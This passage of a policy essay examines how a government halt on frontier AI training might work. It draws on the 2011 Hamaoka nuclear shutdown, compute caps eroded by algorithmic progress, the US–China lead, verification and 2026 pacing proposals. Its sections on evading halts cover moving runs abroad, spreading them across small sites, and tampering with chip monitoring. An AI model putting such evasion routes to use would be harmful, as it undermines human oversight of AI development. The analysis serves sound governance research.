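Chubu did not think its Hamaoka plant was dangerous. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* describes the company's evidence that the site was high enough and well enough protected to survive a tsunami. Without the plant, Chubu expected to spend an extra 700 million yen a day on other fuel, or about 255 billion yen a year (more than $3 billion at the time). It would also have only 770 megawatts of spare capacity at the summer peak.

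The government promised no compensation before the board agreed. When asked about compensation that morning, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, said the government would consider its position if Chubu made a request (Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011)). The company bargained a little. Chubu Electric Power says in *Measures to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka nuclear power* (2011) that it confirmed several points with the economy minister to protect customers, shareholders and the local community from excessive losses.

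Chubu's public explanation for agreeing was that a company with a nuclear plant needs people's trust. A senior official at the company told Asahi Shimbun that the request "carries the weight close to an order". The ministry that delivered the request also oversaw Chubu's prices and housed the agency that inspected its reactors. If Chubu had refused and an earthquake had followed, its managers would never have recovered. The company also had little to fear from competitors, because it was close to a monopoly in its region.

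The government expected the suspension to last two or three years, but the reactors have never restarted. Japan introduced stricter safety standards in 2013, so Chubu needed a regulator's approval as well as the government's goodwill. In September 2026, Chubu decided to withdraw its applications for two of the reactors. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that an independent committee had found that staff were suspected of understating possible earthquake shaking in data they gave the regulator, because they felt pressure from senior managers over the delayed restart. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

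An AI developer waiting for permission to resume training would face similar pressure, but over safety tests instead of earthquake data. A government that halted training by request would still need inspectors who could independently check the developer's results.

### Would an AI group comply?

Japan's telecom companies have given in to this kind of pressure before. When Yoshihide Suga became prime minister in September 2020, he pushed the three largest mobile companies to cut their prices, which the government had no power to set. NTT's mobile company announced a much cheaper plan in December, and SoftBank and KDDI had followed by mid-January. All three depend on the communications ministry for radio frequencies, and the state owns about a third of NTT. They would have the same reasons to comply if the government asked them to stop a training run.

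But the price cuts took four months, and the three companies competed mainly with one another. If all three stopped training, American and Chinese developers would continue. A Japanese business can switch to an American model in an afternoon, whereas Chubu's customers could not easily buy electricity from abroad.

An older case suggests what happens when a company thinks the guidance puts it at a disadvantage. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steel companies to cut production. Sumitomo Metal refused because it considered its quota unfair to a successful exporter. The ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in within about two months because it needed the coal every day.

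The Japanese government has no such control over a developer that already has its chips. It subsidises computing for several AI companies, but withholding the next subsidy would not end the current training run. Electricity is the closest equivalent to coking coal. In the summer of 2011 the government used a legal power to make large customers in eastern Japan cut their peak consumption by 15%. But that power is for shortages, and a group could object that there wasn't one.

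Whether the groups complied would probably depend on the circumstances. If, after a visible accident, the prime minister publicly asked every developer in Japan to pause for a few weeks, they would find it hard to refuse. They might well agree within a week, as Chubu did. If the only evidence was a confidential test result, or the government could not say when the pause would end, they would be more likely to ask for meetings.

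The groups would also lose less from a halt than an American developer would, because their models are some way behind the best. SoftBank's main interest in frontier training is its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI trains its models in the United States, where a request from the Japanese government would have no force.

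## How long a halt in one country would last

A government that has stopped every large training run on its territory still has to deal with developers abroad, models that people have already downloaded, and new methods that let smaller runs achieve more. The halt could delay dangerous capabilities by years or only by weeks, depending on how well the government deals with these problems.

Barnett treats these problems as ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. By his definition, governments have that option if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. A government could therefore keep the option for decades without using it.

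He describes fifteen ways to lose the option, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production | Tampering with the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Better training methods, new kinds of AI and longer computation | Training dispersed over small sites, failed limits on research | |
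| Dangerous models | Developing one, releasing one, or releasing one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI, geopolitical change | AI companies' influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense. Nobody can unlearn a better training method or recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas an election or a frightening accident could quickly change a government's attitude to inspections. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could object that this advice would apply equally in any year, but most of what he recommends now, such as tracking chips and making developers report what their models can do, would be a fairly small burden if the danger never came.

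### Why a cap would have to fall

Suppose better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor g each year. After t years, a run at a fixed cap of T can produce a model that once needed

T × g^t

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. For a cap (T) of 10^26 FLOP and a halt (t) of two years, T × g^t ranges from 10^26 × 3² = 9 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26 × 60² = 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP. The table also shows T / g^t, the level to which the cap would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach.

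| Time since the halt began | A run of 10^26 then matches (g = 3) | A run of 10^26 then matches (g = 60) | Cap needed (g = 3) | Cap needed (g = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| One year | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would prohibit a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP), but better algorithms would let developers reach the same results with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), a developer could legally match what a run of that size achieves today after about 18 months. If g is 60, it would take less than five months.

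The range is probably so wide because researchers measure different things. Some estimate how much computing it takes to train a model to predict text with a given accuracy, which mainly captures improvements in pre-training. Other researchers find the smallest new model that matches an older, larger one on tests of finished models. That method also counts gains from post-training, better data and learning from stronger models' answers, so it tends to give higher figures. Developers also sometimes tune their models for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. CNAS earlier estimated that the cost of training to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year, but that includes better chips as well as better methods.

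If the higher estimates depend on learning from stronger models, a worldwide halt would slow the improvement, because no stronger models would appear. A halt in one country would slow it less, because foreign developers would keep producing stronger models.

A government could order the cap lowered each year, but it would have to guess the rate. Cutting the cap by two thirds each year would be far too little if g were 60, and cutting it by 98% would ban much harmless work if g were 3. A lower cap is also harder to enforce. After two years at the low rate, about 1,200 H100 chips could finish a run at the new cap in nine months, so officials would need to find sites of that size. At the high rate, three H100s could finish such a run in the same time, and no government can track every group of three chips.

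Barnett therefore thinks that a halt of more than a few months would also need limits on research that makes training more efficient. Officials could interview researchers regularly about their work, which might be practical because few people can significantly advance frontier AI. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and an American ban on publishing training methods would face a stronger First Amendment objection than a cap on computing power.

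### Training abroad or in many places

A developer under a halt could quickly send its partly trained model abroad. A one-terabyte file, about the size of the largest downloadable models, takes 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and a saved copy of an unfinished run is typically only a few times larger. Finding chips there would be harder. According to CSET, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing, so American developers that did not want to move to China would have to compete for the rest.

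That tenth is still enough for some large runs. For example, the 35,000 chips that G42 may buy for Abu Dhabi could handle a run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer probably would not move for a six-week pause, since negotiating for the chips could take that long. Moving would be much more attractive if it expected the halt to last two years.

Chinese developers already train abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's argument that they have stayed near the frontier partly through smuggled chips and access to American computing in foreign data centres. It also cites an analysis that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. An American halt that did not cover those foreign data centres would stop American developers while their Chinese competitors kept using American chips.

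One answer is to control who can buy chips. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give countries a strong reason not to shelter a halted developer, at least while so few companies make the chips. It would not affect chips already delivered. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Barnett also suggests fitting new chips with a device that must confirm their location before they will work.

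A developer might also spread a training run across many small sites. Ordinary training needs fast connections between chips, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish such methods. If these methods become good enough, each site could be too small to attract attention even though the whole run was far above the cap.

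Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, requiring smaller clusters to register, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each measure would intrude on a larger number of ordinary users, and a skilled developer might still avoid detection. Covert cryptocurrency miners similarly evaded China's ban, although a frontier training run currently needs far more machines than a profitable mine.

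### Models that already exist

A halt on training does not affect models that people can already download, and the best of these are only a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

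Anyone with a modest cluster can train a downloaded model further. The extra computing may be far below the cap. Even if a halt order also counted the original developer's training, officials would struggle to find the people doing the further training. Barnett would let people keep running today's models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. If a downloadable model turned out to be that dangerous, a halt on training would have come too late.

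Existing models can also help to develop better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A halt could encourage this use by freeing the chips that had been training the next model. Developers could use those chips to run thousands of copies of their current model to work on training methods. Past estimates of g may therefore be too low for the period of the halt.

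*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, would close this gap by regulating how companies use all their computing power. During a pause, companies could run chips only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. A milder rule would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance. A company could still prepare training data before the pause began, and its human researchers could go on making models cheaper to run, but it could not carry out frontier training.

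### The rivalry objection

The best-known argument against a halt in one country is that its rivals would carry on training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and other technology figures argued in September that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same concerns catch up. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in developing AI. The two worries are that the United States might lose an economic or military advantage, and that a dangerous model might be built anyway, a little later and in China.

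How long the United States could stop before either happened depends on its lead, and 2026 estimates of that lead differ. In the spring, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months in earlier estimates. Raschka's 93 days for Kimi is close to the top of that range. In the summer, the AI Futures Project estimated a lead of four to eight months in raw capability. Part of the difference may come from unreleased models. Raschka compared public models, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's July incident involved an unreleased system more capable than anything the company sold.

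The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the American lead itself. It reasons that Chinese developers get much of their progress from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so they would slow down too without new American models to learn from. Graylin doubts that Chinese progress depends so heavily on copying, pointing out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. If he is right, China would catch up in less than a year, perhaps in not much more time than the current lead. A year therefore looks like an optimistic estimate of how long the United States could halt before China caught up.

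Graylin also questions whether being first matters so much. He argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors soon copy any advance, just as the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. This is a reasonable response to the fear of losing an advantage, but it doesn't address the fear that someone else will build the dangerous model.

### Replies to the objection

The simplest reply is to keep the pause shorter than the American lead over China. Amodei accepts this limit for democracies acting without China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead in a longer pause. On Raschka's figure, a six-week pause would use up almost half of the lead. The government could repeat such a pause only if American developers rebuilt the lead in between. They might well do so, since the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China according to CSET, and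 ten times as much according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state. If they race ahead, China might steal their new models soon after they build them. A pause could leave the companies with a larger lead later if they used it to improve their security, but a halt on training alone would not make them do that.

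For a longer halt, the United States and China would have to stop together and be able to check on each other. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year for a halt by the United States alone. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. For AI, inspectors could use satellite images and records of power use and chip sales. If neither government trusted the monitoring of working chips, each could switch its chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm it. That would be expensive, because those chips couldn't run existing models either.

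Neither government seemed ready for this in 2026. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as young, and it is not yet clear what is technically possible. In September China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering, and President Trump indicated that he was not interested. Singer thinks China's position may change if its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models. In October China's commerce ministry offered to cooperate on the danger of losing control of AI, which gives this view some support, but the offer did not include a halt.

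IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. That seems sensible whether or not one supports a halt. Barnett considers a refusal of inspections reversible, but the spread of better methods almost impossible to reverse. If governments wait for political agreement before developing verification tools, the agreement could therefore come too late.

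During an international halt, companies would accumulate chips that they could not use for frontier training. The AI Futures Project warns that they could advance very quickly once the halt ended. The longer the halt, the more carefully governments would need to control the restart.

### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Few of the prominent proposals of 2026 call for an immediate halt to training, although Bernie Sanders's bill in Congress would impose a pause. The July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. Signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their number grew from 1,171 in late July to 1,293 by mid-September, according to Perez. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the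 signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone further than the statement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

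Amodei's essay of 12 September does ask companies to slow down, but it states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
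- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify compliance.

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than most estimates of the American lead, so the full benefit would depend on the third step, which he expects to be hard.

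Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards that developers needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed working through. But the companies had not agreed on what to limit. Leicht and Singer list possibilities including a model's capabilities, the computing spent on research, and the balance between running current models and developing new ones. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused to join, almost as much risk would remain.

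The AI Futures Project comes closer to proposing a halt. In July it published a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Its later proposals for the United States alone begin with an optional temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies would then resume under temporary limits, which the government could loosen if China was about to pull ahead. Ideally, an international agreement would replace these limits. Under one version, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they published, leaving 5% for improving their models. Regulators would not have to judge which research was really about safety, because a company would gain little from funding advances that its competitors could read. The group prefers a limit on each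 company's risk, judged by independent assessors, but acknowledges that a government could misuse such a system against a company it disliked.

The group believes the US government could require pacing now with almost no preparation. That may be true practically, since a handful of companies do most of the training, but it understates the legal difficulty, because the group itself says some of its measures may need approval from Congress.

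Its members also disagree about when to start strict pacing. They are confident it would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think strict pacing would clearly be good today, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. All of them would begin milder trials now, such as requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research.
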